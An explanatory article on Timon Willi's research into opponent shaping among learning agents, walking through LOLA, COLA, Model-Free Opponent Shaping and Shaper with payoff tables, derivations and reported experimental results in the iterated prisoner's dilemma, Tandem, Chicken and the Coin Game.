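# Timon Willi on opponent shaping and cooperation among learning agents

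## Who is Timon Willi, and what problem does opponent shaping address?

Timon Willi is a machine-learning researcher who has studied how artificial agents learn when the agents around them are learning too. He took his doctorate at the University of Oxford under Jakob Foerster, whose group, FLAIR, works on reinforcement learning, the training of software agents by trial and error with numerical rewards. His thesis, *Intelligent Interaction at Scale* (2026), collects research from October 2021 to April 2025. Half of it covers influence between agents, mainly opponent shaping, in which a learning agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what other agents learn. The other half covers the internal structure of a single agent. Neural networks for reinforcement learning often stop improving, or get worse, when researchers enlarge them. Willi and his co-authors found that performance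 can rise with size if the networks use mixture-of-experts layers, which consist of several specialised sub-networks and a router that divides the input among them.

Willi's public record consists of technical papers, nearly all of them joint. ML Anthology's *Willi, Timon* lists 14 publications up to 2024, all with co-authors. Willi shares first authorship of *COLA* (2022), on agents that shape each other, with Alistair Letcher and Johannes Treutlein. Willi co-developed the idea and ran the experiments, while Treutlein and Letcher supplied the final proofs. Chris Lu is the first author of *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), which is not a chapter of Willi's thesis. Akbir Khan, Willi and Newton Kwan share first authorship of the paper that introduced Shaper, a later method. Johan Obando-Ceron led or co-led both mixture-of-experts papers. Since 2025 Willi has worked mostly on language models.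 *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists him at Meta Superintelligence Labs as of February 2026.

### Why independent learners end up defecting

Opponent shaping is meant for general-sum games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, the passengers of two self-driving cars at a junction all want to avoid a crash, but those in each car also want to go first. When Willi began his doctorate, most research on deep reinforcement learning with several agents dealt with simpler cases, either contests such as Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, or teams whose members share one reward.

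The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and Willi's papers take their payoffs from Foerster, Chen and colleagues' *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). In each cell the agent's payoff comes first:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

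Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the co-player does (0 instead of −1, or −2 instead of −3), and lowers the co-player's payoff by 2. In a single round, two self-interested players therefore both defect and get −2 each, although they would each get −1 if both cooperated.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players play repeatedly and each sees the previous moves, so a player can respond to a defection. The best-known way to do this is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move.

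Suppose an agent faces a tit-for-tat player, and a reward one round later counts for 0.96 of a reward now, the discount factor Foerster and colleagues used. Constant cooperation brings −1 in every round, for a discounted average of −1. Constant defection brings 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for an average of 0.96 × (−2) = −1.92. Against a player who always cooperates, the same two strategies would earn −1 and 0, and against one who always defects, −3 and −2. So with the same payoff table, defection is the better of the two strategies to learn against either of these players, but cooperation is better against tit-for-tat.

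Suppose a co-player cooperates with probability p after the agent cooperates and with probability q after the agent defects, so p − q measures how strongly it reacts. Cooperating once more lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now. It also raises the chance that the co-player cooperates in the next round by p − q. That cooperation adds 2 to the agent's payoff, so the expected return is 0.96 × 2 × (p − q). If the agent's later moves stay the same, cooperating benefits the agent only when p − q exceeds about 0.52. This difference is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who ignores what the agent does.

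A naive learner is an agent that improves its own result while treating co-players as fixed. Its policy is a rule that turns what it has observed into what it does. In the IPD with one round of memory, the policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. At each update, the learner works out how to change these probabilities to raise its own return against the co-player's current policy, then takes a small step in that direction, which is called the gradient.

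Two naive learners with random starting policies react only weakly to each other. The difference p − q is usually well below 0.52, so both gradients point towards defection. As each agent becomes less cooperative, its p and q both fall, the gap between them closes, and the other agent's small incentive to cooperate disappears. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of naive learners ended training with an average reward of −1.98 a round across 50 runs, which is almost total defection.

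A naive learner would do well against a fixed tit-for-tat player, since it would learn to cooperate. When both players are naive learners, however, neither has a reason to adopt tit-for-tat. Reciprocity helps a player by changing what the other learns, but a naive learner ignores this effect because it treats the other player's policy as fixed. In fact both update at the same time, so each adapts to a policy that the other has already changed. Mutual defection and mutual tit-for-tat are both Nash equilibria of the IPD, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Ordinary learning usually fails to reach mutual tit-for-tat, the better of the two.

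### How LOLA rewards reciprocity

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the method in Foerster and colleagues' paper, makes an agent account for its co-player's learning. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* announced the work in September 2017 and described it as "a small step towards agents that model other minds". The mechanism is narrower than that phrase suggests, since it consists of one extra term in a gradient.

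In the notation of Willi's papers, agent 1 has parameters θ1 and its co-player has parameters θ2. Agent 1's loss is L1(θ1, θ2), where a lower loss means a better result. A naive agent 1 changes θ1 to reduce L1(θ1, θ2) with θ2 held fixed. A LOLA agent begins by computing the step that a naive co-player would take next:

Δθ2 = −α ∇2 L2(θ1, θ2)

Here ∇2 L2 is the gradient of the co-player's loss with respect to the co-player's own parameters. The number α is the look-ahead rate, the learning rate that the shaping agent assumes its co-player uses. The LOLA agent then changes θ1 to reduce the loss it would have after that step:

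L1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2)

Other researchers had already built agents that predict a co-player's next update. Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser did so in 2010, but their agents took the predicted update as given and looked for the best reply to it. LOLA uses the fact that Δθ2 itself depends on θ1, because what the co-player learns next depends on how agent 1 is playing now. So a LOLA agent differentiates through the co-player's step. For small steps the new loss is roughly L1 + (∇2 L1) · Δθ2, and its gradient with respect to θ1 contains a term that neither a naive learner nor a mere predictor has:

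(∇1 Δθ2)ᵀ ∇2 L1

The factor ∇2 L1 measures how agent 1's loss changes when the co-player's parameters move. The factor ∇1 Δθ2 measures how changes to agent 1's own parameters redirect that movement. Their product measures how much agent 1 can gain by steering the co-player.

In the IPD, agent 1 is better off when the co-player becomes more cooperative. By the arithmetic above, the co-player's next step will be towards cooperation if agent 1's p is high enough and its q is low enough. The extra term therefore pushes agent 1 to cooperate more often after cooperation and less often after defection, which at the extreme is tit-for-tat.

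LOLA agents learn to reciprocate out of self-interest, through the learning rule alone. Their loss gives no weight to the co-player's welfare, and nobody programs tit-for-tat into them. In the same period, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich obtained reciprocity by training one cooperative policy and one defecting policy and building in a rule for switching between them.

### What LOLA achieved

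Two LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged −1.06 a round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, close to the −1 of full cooperation. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit-for-tat play at 81% for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learning. The 20.8% cannot be a rate of cooperation, because naive learners averaged −1.98 and would have averaged about −1.8 if a fifth of the pairs had been cooperating. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled play, as they would in any larger game, LOLA's average fell to −1.17 and its tit-for-tat figure to 66.4%.

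The researchers also paired agents that used different learning rules. Two naive learners got −1.99 each, and two LOLA agents got −1.04 each. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. If each side could choose its learning rule, LOLA would therefore be the better choice whatever the other side picked, and, unlike defection in the prisoner's dilemma, it would leave both best off if both chose it. In a round-robin tournament against four older multi-agent learning algorithms, LOLA had the highest average return in the IPD.

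A naive learner does better against a LOLA agent than against another naive learner, but the LOLA agent gets the larger share of the improvement. The term that produces cooperation between two LOLA agents also lets one of them take more from a co-player that does no shaping. Foerster and colleagues described LOLA as a way to exploit a naive learner, and expected that someone could find a way to exploit LOLA in turn unless it proved to be an equilibrium among learning rules. They tested this once, using a second-order agent that assumes its co-player is a LOLA agent. It gained nothing against LOLA, and both agents did worse (−1.17 and −1.14) than two ordinary LOLA agents. The test covered only gradient-based exploitation, and the researchers left other search methods for later work.

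The same paper also tested LOLA on policies with more than five numbers, using the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich had devised. A red and a blue agent move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If both agents grab everything, each can expect a total of 0. Cooperating means leaving the other's coins alone, which takes a series of moves rather than a single choice, so the agents needed recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step. Naive learners picked up coins of both colours indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

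### Where LOLA falls short

LOLA's formula treats the co-player as a naive learner. Apart from the guess at the co-player's learning rate, this is correct when the co-player is a naive learner, but it is false when two LOLA agents play each other, the pairing that produced the most cooperation in the 2017 experiments. Each agent then computes its update as though only it were shaping the other, which Willi and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour. They developed COLA to try to remove this contradiction.

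A LOLA agent also needs its co-player's parameters and loss function, and second derivatives of that loss, to compute Δθ2 and differentiate through it. Two programs in one simulation can share all this, but two competing firms' trading systems presumably would not. In the Coin Game, Foerster and colleagues had each agent estimate the co-player's policy from its observed moves and use the estimate in place of the real parameters. The share of own-colour coins fell from about 80% to about 60%, compared with around half for picking up coins at random, so some cooperation survived, but not much. Part of the difficulty is that many different parameter settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour, so an agent cannot recover the actual parameters by watching its co-player. Estimates of the second derivatives from sampled play also vary a lot, which makes learning unstable.

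LOLA also accounts for only one update ahead, so it misses plans that lose at first but gain after the co-player has gone through dozens of updates. An agent could in principle differentiate through more of the co-player's steps, but Lu and colleagues regard this as intractable for more than a few, and they call LOLA and its relatives "myopic" for that reason. In their matrix-game experiments, agents go through 100 updates, and a LOLA agent would account for only one at a time. Model-Free Opponent Shaping learns to shape the co-player over whole sequences of updates, without second derivatives or access to the co-player's learning algorithm, although in the matrix games it still observes the co-player's policy parameters. Shaper later extended opponent shaping to larger games with longer horizons.

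## What happens when both agents try to shape each other?

LOLA treats its co-player as a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, each is wrong about the other. In *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, Letcher (2018) suspected that this mistake partly explained why, in one simple game, two LOLA agents leave a good outcome and end up with worse results for both. Letcher, Willi, Treutlein and Foerster tested this suspicion in *COLA* (Consistent LOLA) in 2022. They defined what it would take for two shaping agents to be right about each other and trained neural networks to meet that definition, but the failure remained.

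### From higher-order LOLA to consistency

An obvious repair is to have each agent assume that the other is a LOLA agent. Foerster and colleagues had already described this idea as higher-order LOLA. Suppose agent 1 believes that agent 2's next step will be g2, and agent 2 believes that agent 1's next step will be g1. Both beliefs are functions of the current parameters θ1 and θ2. Each agent then reduces the loss it expects to have after the other's step:

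step of agent 1 = −α ∇1 L1(θ1, θ2 + g2)

step of agent 2 = −α ∇2 L2(θ1 + g1, θ2)

As in LOLA, the gradient ∇1 also runs through g2, which produces the shaping. If both beliefs are zero, the formulas give the steps of naive learners. Using those naive steps as the beliefs gives LOLA, using LOLA's steps gives second-order LOLA, and so on. Each higher order needs one more order of derivatives, and Foerster and colleagues noted that even third-order derivatives are hard to estimate from sampled play. No finite order solves the problem, because two agents of order n each expect the other to be of order n − 1.

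If the steps settle down as the order rises, their limit is infinite-order LOLA. Willi and colleagues proved that two such agents predict each other's steps correctly, provided the gradients of the steps converge as well. Suppose two update functions, f1 and f2, turn the players' current parameters into steps. Willi and colleagues call the pair consistent if, whatever those parameters are,

f1 = −α ∇1 L1(θ1, θ2 + f2)

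f2 = −α ∇2 L2(θ1 + f1, θ2)

The agents take the steps that they assume, with α as both the look-ahead rate and their own learning rate.

COLA skips the recursion and solves these two equations directly. Two neural networks take both players' parameters as input and output the steps f1 and f2. Training draws random pairs of parameters, measures how far each equation is from holding, and adjusts the networks to shrink that mismatch, which is called the consistency loss. The networks learn an update rule, which the researchers afterwards use to train players in the game. Measuring the mismatch requires first derivatives, and reducing it requires differentiating once more, so COLA never needs more than second derivatives.

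### The Tandem game

The game in which LOLA fails is called Tandem, and Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, describe it as a tandem bicycle whose two riders face opposite directions. They push their pedals with forces x and y, and their losses are

L1 = (x + y)² − 2x

L2 = (x + y)² − 2y

The squared term penalises the riders for working against each other, and the other term rewards each of them for pedalling forwards.

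A stable fixed point is a point where each player's own gradient is zero and small disturbances do not grow, as long as the learning steps are small. It is the counterpart of a local minimum when there is more than one loss. In Tandem, each player's own gradient is 2(x + y) − 2, so the stable fixed points are all the points where x + y = 1. One is x = y = 0.5, where both losses are 0.

Suppose two LOLA agents start there with a look-ahead rate of 1. Player 1 expects player 2 to take the naive step 2 − 2(x + y), which falls by 2 for every unit that x rises. Raising x therefore seems to lower player 1's loss, so player 1 moves by +4. Player 2 reasons the same way, and both arrive at 4.5, each with a loss of 81 − 9 = 72.

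Higher orders do worse. Willi and colleagues showed that at this rate the step of order n is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y), which grows without limit as n increases, so infinite-order LOLA does not exist here. But a consistent pair does exist, in which both players use the update 1 − (x + y)/2. If player 2 uses this update, player 1 expects the sum x + y to become (x + y)/2 + 1, and so expects a loss of ((x + y)/2 + 1)² − 2x. The gradient of this loss with respect to x is (x + y)/2 − 1, and its negative is the same update.

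The table applies each rule once from x = y = 0.5:

| Rule, at rate 1 | Step of each player | Value at x = y = 0.5 | Loss of each player afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive learning | 2 − 2(x + y) | 0 | 0 |
| LOLA | 6 − 2(x + y) | +4 | 72 |
| Second-order LOLA | 14 − 2(x + y) | +12 | 600 |
| Consistent pair | 1 − (x + y)/2 | +0.5 | 2 |

The consistent players move to x = y = 1 and stay there, because their step is 0 at that point. Each has a loss of 2, but both could have had 0 by not moving. These figures are calculated from Willi and colleagues' definition. Their own proof uses a second consistent pair, −2(x + y + 1), which moves each player by −4 from the same starting point. They also proved that, at any look-ahead rate, no consistent pair of linear updates can preserve more than one of Tandem's infinitely many stable fixed points.

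So the "arrogant" behaviour did not come only from a wrong belief about the co-player. At x = y = 0.5, each consistent player correctly predicts that the other will move by +0.5. If the first player took that move as fixed, it would lower x by 1. But the shaping term also includes an assumed influence on the other player, whose step would shrink by half a unit for every unit that x was larger, so the first player raises x by 0.5 instead. This counts the influence too early, because both players move at once and, as Letcher and colleagues had pointed out, a co-player cannot see the updated parameters until the next step.

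Consistency seems to reduce the damage. For the consistent pair that approaches naive learning as the rate α shrinks, the average loss at rest is 2α, or 0.2 at a rate of 0.1. In Letcher and colleagues' experiments at that rate, pairs of LOLA agents ended with an average loss of 4/9, or about 0.44.

Poor training also does not explain why the players trained with COLA did not settle at the stable fixed points, because COLA's networks had solved the equations almost perfectly. At rate 1 in Tandem, the consistency loss was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for COLA, compared with 128 for LOLA (8 squared for each player) and 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA.

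### Methods that weaken or drop the shaping

In *Competitive Gradient Descent*, Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019) proposed a method in which both players jump at every step to the Nash equilibrium of a simplified local version of their game. The formula for the jump contains a matrix inverse, which can be expanded as a series. The first term is the naive step, the next allows for a co-player who takes the naive step, and so on. They wrote that this series "would recover high order LOLA". If this had been right, COLA would have been unnecessary, because the formula would give infinite-order LOLA directly, without recursion or training.

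Willi and colleagues proved that Competitive Gradient Descent does not recover higher-order LOLA as a series expansion. The series accounts for the co-player's step but never differentiates through it, so it lacks the shaping term. If truncated after the first correction, it matches LookAhead, Zhang and Lesser's 2010 method, which predicts a co-player's update without trying to influence it. In the Tandem game with a learning rate of 1, Competitive Gradient Descent moves each player by (2/3)(1 − x − y), which is 0 at every stable fixed point. Because it does no shaping, it avoids LOLA's arrogance but also ends in mutual defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

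Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which Letcher and colleagues introduced along with Tandem, adds a variable amount of shaping to LookAhead to try to get both benefits. At every step, the algorithm recalculates a weight p between 0 (pure LookAhead) and 1 (full LOLA). It lowers p whenever the shaping term would turn the update against LookAhead's direction. It also reduces p towards 0 when the players' own gradients become small, so the shaping fades out near a fixed point.

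Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to stable fixed points if it starts close enough to them and the learning rate is small enough. In 300 Tandem runs at a learning rate of 0.1, SOS had an average loss of 0, and in the IPD it learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA. SOS is therefore a better fix than COLA for the problem of leaving good fixed points, but its agents still model each other as naive learners.

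COLA does better at large rates. In a game with losses xy and −xy, whose only equilibrium is x = y = 0, Willi and colleagues proved that LOLA and SOS diverge at any rate above 1. The consistent linear update converges at every rate, and faster at higher ones. Their formulas imply that, at a rate of 2, one LOLA step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about 7.3, while one consistent step cuts it to about a quarter.

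### What COLA learned in other games

In the Ultimatum game, player 1 has $10 and proposes either a fair split of $5 each or an unfair one of $8 and $2. Player 2 always accepts the fair split but can reject the unfair one, which leaves both with nothing. If player 2 accepts unfair offers with probability p, an unfair offer earns player 1 an average of 8p dollars, so a fair offer earns more only when p is below 5/8. A naive player 2 always learns to accept more often, since $2 is better than nothing. A shaping player 2 can gain by rejecting, because rejection teaches player 1 to make fair offers. Player 1 has an incentive to make unfair offers, since they teach player 2 to accept them.

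Every method Willi and colleagues tested reached the unfair split at low look-ahead rates. At a high rate, only COLA reached the fair split consistently, unlike LOLA, SOS and Competitive Gradient Descent. They count this among COLA's "prosocial" solutions, though both splits total $10, so the extra $3 player 2 gets in the fair split comes from player 1.

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other +1. If neither does, they crash and get −100 each. At a high rate, players trained by COLA swerved, while those trained by SOS and by the usual approximate form of LOLA crashed. Consistency probably did not make the difference, because Competitive Gradient Descent and fourth-order LOLA also swerved, though both were less consistent than SOS. At a rate of 0.5, their consistency losses were 2,330 and 4,320, compared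 with 475 for SOS. Exact LOLA, which puts the co-player's predicted step into the loss function without approximating, swerved too.

The IPD results are weaker. At a look-ahead rate of 0.03, all the methods ended in mutual defection. At a rate of 1, COLA's players came close to the best possible total payoff, but so did those of LOLA and SOS, which both learned tit-for-tat. Willi and colleagues say in their introduction that COLA, unlike LOLA, does not find tit-for-tat, but their results section reports a noisier strategy "qualitatively similar to tit-for-tat", and their conference slides also call it similar. The two descriptions are compatible if the players reciprocate only loosely. Under either description, COLA has no demonstrated advantage over LOLA in the game that made LOLA known.

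COLA was also only roughly consistent in the IPD. At a look-ahead rate of 1, its consistency loss was about 1.06, far below the 381 of fourth-order LOLA but far above the 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ that COLA reached in Tandem. At a rate of 0.03, its loss was 0.16, against 0.002 for plain LOLA. When the rate is that small, a LOLA step hardly differs from a naive one, so LOLA's assumption of a naive opponent is nearly true, and the errors of COLA's networks are larger than the error they are meant to remove. The IPD results are therefore weak evidence of how perfectly consistent agents would play.

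### Sensitivity to how a policy is written down

COLA also keeps a weakness that *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) identified in LOLA at about the same time. LOLA takes its steps in parameter space, so the result depends on which parameters encode a behaviour. Zhao and colleagues took two neural networks with different weights but identical play in the IPD, and after a single LOLA update the two played very differently. They also rewrote the five-number IPD policy in different coordinates that could still express every possible strategy. LOLA then failed to find tit-for-tat in any of the 20 runs.

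Their method, Proximal LOLA (POLA), measures step size by how much the agent's behaviour changes. Agent 1 looks for the new policy that minimises the sum of its loss after agent 2's response and a penalty for changing its own behaviour. It assumes that agent 2 responds by solving a similar problem. These problems depend on the agents' parameters only through the behaviour they produce, so if each has a single solution, two agents that behave alike still behave alike after the update. Solving the problems exactly is usually intractable, so Zhao and colleagues approximated the solutions with repeated gradient steps, which require many rounds of simulated play.

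Zhao and colleagues tested POLA on recurrent networks that remember the whole history of an IPD. Pairs of POLA agents nearly always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a player who always defects, whereas pairs of LOLA agents often ended up defecting. POLA agents also cooperated more than LOLA agents in the Coin Game. Both results largely held when the agents had to infer each other's policies from observed moves. *COLA* offers weaker evidence for use with neural-network players, because its players have at most five parameters each. But Zhao and colleagues note that POLA agents are not consistent with each other, while COLA's updates depend on how the policy is parameterised, and they suggest combining the two methods in future work.

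### What COLA requires

Willi and colleagues studied only two-player games and left larger games and more players to later work. They do not know whether the consistency equations have a solution in every game. A game can also have several solutions, as Tandem does, so two agents trained separately could learn different ones and again be wrong about each other. This risk looked small in Tandem and in Matching Pennies, a game of matching coins, where repeated training runs produced nearly identical updates.

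A larger obstacle is that COLA's consistency holds only when both players use it. A COLA agent paired with a naive learner would wrongly predict that its partner is trying to shape it, the reverse of LOLA's mistake. Training COLA also requires both players' loss functions, and the resulting update rule needs both players' current parameters at every step. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, note that SOS, COLA and POLA all require the co-player's payoffs and learning rule, as well as its parameters or, for one version of POLA, a model fitted to its moves. Model-Free Opponent Shaping avoids the regress of mutual predictions by making no assumption about how the co-player learns.

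## Can an agent shape co-players it cannot see inside?

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) uses trial and error in place of the calculations in LOLA and COLA. An M-FOS agent plays repeatedly against a learning co-player, and a standard optimiser reinforces the behaviour that brings the agent the most reward over the co-player's whole course of learning. Lu and colleagues call the method model-free because the agent has no model of how the co-player learns.

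### The meta-game

M-FOS treats shaping as a meta-game in which each move lasts a whole episode of the original game. The state is both players' policies from the last episode. M-FOS's move is the policy it will play in the next episode, and its reward is the return from that episode. In the IPD, each player's policy consists of five probabilities, so the state has ten and a move has five.

Training proceeds in runs of 100 episodes, and both players start each run with random policies. After every episode, the co-player updates its policy by its own learning rule, while M-FOS's neural network, the meta-policy, takes the state as input and outputs M-FOS's next policy. The network stays fixed during the run. When the run ends, the optimiser adjusts the network to raise M-FOS's total reward over the 100 episodes, and another run begins against a new co-player. Because the network is trained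 on total reward, M-FOS can learn to give up reward early on if that changes the co-player's behaviour in a way that brings M-FOS more reward later.

When two M-FOS agents train together, each treats the other as part of its environment. This avoids the regress of higher-order LOLA, but it in effect makes both agents naive learners one level up, so they could settle in a bad equilibrium of the meta-game, just as naive learners do in the IPD. Lu and colleagues reduce this risk by training each M-FOS agent against only naive learners at first, then slowly replacing them with other M-FOS agents as the probability of meeting a naive learner falls from 1 to 0.

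### Results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 a round over the 100 updates, while the naive learner averaged −2.14. When LOLA played a naive learner, LOLA averaged −1.30 and the naive learner −1.52. The two players' combined payoff was highest with M-FOS (−2.65, compared with −2.82 with LOLA and −3.96 for two naive learners), but the naive learner facing M-FOS did worse than it would have in mutual defection.

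M-FOS also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. Foerster and colleagues had expected that someone might find a way to exploit LOLA, and Lu and colleagues believe that M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to do so. When two M-FOS agents played each other, they averaged −1.01 each, which is almost full cooperation, and their final policies were close to tit-for-tat.

These figures come from the paper's main table, which gives the better of two optimisers for each pairing. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves the network by gradient steps of limited size. The other is a genetic algorithm, which tries out many randomly altered networks and keeps the best. The appendix lists them separately, with M-FOS's payoff first:

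| Co-player | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.745, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |
| M-FOS | −1.01, −1.01 | not reported |

(M-MAML is a baseline that learns a good starting policy and afterwards updates like a naive learner.)

Only the version of M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm exploited LOLA. The PPO version roughly tied with LOLA, and both sides did better than two LOLA agents do together (−1.09 each in these experiments). So LOLA is exploitable, but an agent trained to shape it may also end up cooperating with it, depending on the optimiser. The paper's claim that M-FOS scores better than mutual cooperation against every other algorithm depends on choosing the optimiser separately for each opponent, since PPO scored −1.03 against LOLA,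 slightly worse than the −1 for mutual cooperation.

M-FOS also had the advantage of training against each kind of co-player. LOLA had no such training, although it did have the exact formula for a naive learner's next update.

### Extortion

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that the IPD contains extortion strategies. These make cooperation the co-player's best reply, but the extorter takes the larger share of the gain. Suppose a player cooperates with probability 5/7 after the co-player cooperates and never after it defects. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.71. This is above the 0.52 at which cooperating starts to pay under the payoffs and discounting used here, so the co-player does best by always cooperating. In the long run it then gets −1.57 a round and the extorter −0.71. Compared with mutual defection at −2 each, the co-player gains 0.43 and the extorter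 1.29, three times as much. The ratio stays the same however often the co-player cooperates:

extorter's payoff + 2 = 3 × (co-player's payoff + 2)

A fixed linear relation of this kind characterizes the strategies that Press and Dyson found. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes M-FOS's strategy in similar terms, as one that answers defection with defection but answers cooperation with cooperation only most of the time.

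To bring this strategy out, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a co-player that sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71 (the match with the example above is a coincidence), and the two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS. M-FOS could exploit this co-player despite its foresight because that foresight covers only the next episode. The co-player takes M-FOS's policy as given, and the best reply to an extorter is to cooperate. It could do better only by refusing to cooperate until M-FOS changed its policy, which would require it to shape M-FOS in turn.

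Extortion alone cannot push a best-responding player below −2, because a player who always defects gets −2 or 0 in every round. The naive learner gets −2.14 because it takes only one gradient step at a time. M-FOS begins by playing tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates often, then alternates between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. While M-FOS defects, the learner gets −3 every time it cooperates, and it needs several updates to stop cooperating. When M-FOS returns to the extortion-like policy, the learner becomes more cooperative again, so it never settles on constant defection, which would guarantee it at least −2.

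Similar cycling helped M-FOS in the iterated version of Matching Pennies, where one player wins 1 if the coins match and the other wins 1 if they differ. At the equilibrium, both choose at random and average 0. LOLA drifted towards that equilibrium and averaged only 0.02 against a naive learner. M-FOS kept moving the learner towards policies that M-FOS could exploit, and averaged 0.20.

### Commitment in Chicken

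Chicken rewards whoever commits first to driving straight, if the other player gives way. LOLA commits to driving straight after a single update from most random starting policies. Against a naive learner it earned 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. But two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each. A crash gives −100, so they crashed about 86% of the time. Lu and colleagues write LOLA in its exact form, but exact LOLA swerved in the experiments for *COLA*, so the outcome probably depends on learning rates and starting policies.

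M-FOS lost to LOLA in this game, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. By default, M-FOS must start with a random policy, and LOLA had committed itself before M-FOS could influence it. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its first policy as well, M-FOS scored 0.5 and LOLA −1.5. Two M-FOS agents playing each other averaged −0.01, so they almost always swerved.

### Why whole policies do not scale

In the matrix games, M-FOS takes its co-player's whole policy as input. That policy consists of only five probabilities, and this approach would be impractical for a neural network with thousands of weights.

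*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which Willi co-wrote, analyses how many samples a shaper needs to learn. It studies R-FOS, a simplified M-FOS that rounds every policy to the nearest point on a grid and stores its estimates in a lookup table. If the original game has S states, A actions and n players, each player's policy is a table of S × A numbers, so the meta-game's state contains n × S × A numbers. The number of possible meta-states grows exponentially with that product. With two players, five states and two actions, each meta-state contains 20 numbers, and allowing only ten values for each number gives 10²⁰ possible meta-states. The number of samples that guarantees a nearly optimal policy, with high probability and up to an error from the rounding, grows with the square of the number of meta-states.

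The researchers also proved a bound for agents that see past play rather than policies. This bound grows exponentially with the length of play the agents remember. In one-shot Matching Pennies, each extra step of memory multiplies it by 16. Fung and colleagues trained agents with memories of two, three and four steps and judged the growth in training time consistent with that factor. They had to simplify even this small game because the full table was too large for computer memory, and they could not run R-FOS on any of the more complex games from the M-FOS paper.

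The result is an upper bound for a method that must visit each table entry many times. M-FOS may need far fewer samples with neural networks, which can treat similar situations alike, but the theorem gives no estimate of how many. The theorem also applies only to shaping naive learners, and Fung and colleagues left self-play for later work.

For larger games, Lu and colleagues had already stopped using whole policies as inputs and outputs. In their Coin Game version, one recurrent network processes the play from the last episode and outputs a short vector of numbers. A second network takes this vector as an extra input while it plays the next episode. M-FOS therefore had access only to its co-player's behaviour. Against a PPO learner, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the learner scored −24.62. Two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25 each, and two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each.

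### Shaper

Khan, Willi and colleagues argued in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2024) that the second network was unnecessary. They distinguished between memory of the current episode, which a shaping agent needs in order to reward or punish moves as tit-for-tat does, and memory of earlier episodes, which it needs in order to track how the co-player is learning. Their method, Shaper, uses a single recurrent network for both. The network's memory carries over from one episode to the next while the co-player updates, and resets only at the end of a trial, which is the co-player's whole course of learning. Shaper's weights change only between trials, an arrangement that *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adopted for language models.

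One test checked whether Shaper used the longer memory. In an IPD trial, the co-player stopped learning after two episodes, so the best strategy from then on was to stop shaping it and exploit its fixed policy. Shaper adapted and averaged −0.8, while a version whose memory reset after every episode did not adapt and averaged −1.25.

The main experiments compared Shaper with M-FOS and with the Good Shepherd, a method without memory that Jan Balaguer and colleagues had published at about the same time as M-FOS. Every co-player was a naive learner. The table gives the shaping agent's reward first, per round in the IPD and per episode in the two grid games:

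| Agent | IPD | IPD in the Matrix | Coin Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 22.44, 21.49 | 4.63, −3.35 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 15.49, 23.88 | 3.13, 2.27 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 16.16, 24.35 | 5.44, −4.17 |
| Two naive learners | −2.0, −2.0 | 5.56, 5.56 | 0.47, 0.26 |

In the plain IPD, Shaper was the harshest exploiter of the three. Its co-player cooperated in nearly every round while Shaper defected.

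"IPD in the Matrix" turns the same dilemma into a game of movement on an 8 × 8 grid. The agents see only part of the grid and collect two kinds of coin, Cooperate and Defect. When one agent hits another with a beam, both receive prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. Cooperating takes a series of moves, because the mix of coins an agent has collected sets its probability of cooperating. For example, an agent with three Defect coins and one Cooperate coin has a 25% chance of cooperating.

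Here Shaper and its co-player both earned about four times as much as naive learners. With M-FOS and the Good Shepherd, the co-player earned more than the agent shaping it. Shaper's result also lasted when Khan and colleagues let the co-player keep learning for 1,000 episodes, with rewards of 21.94 and 22.40.

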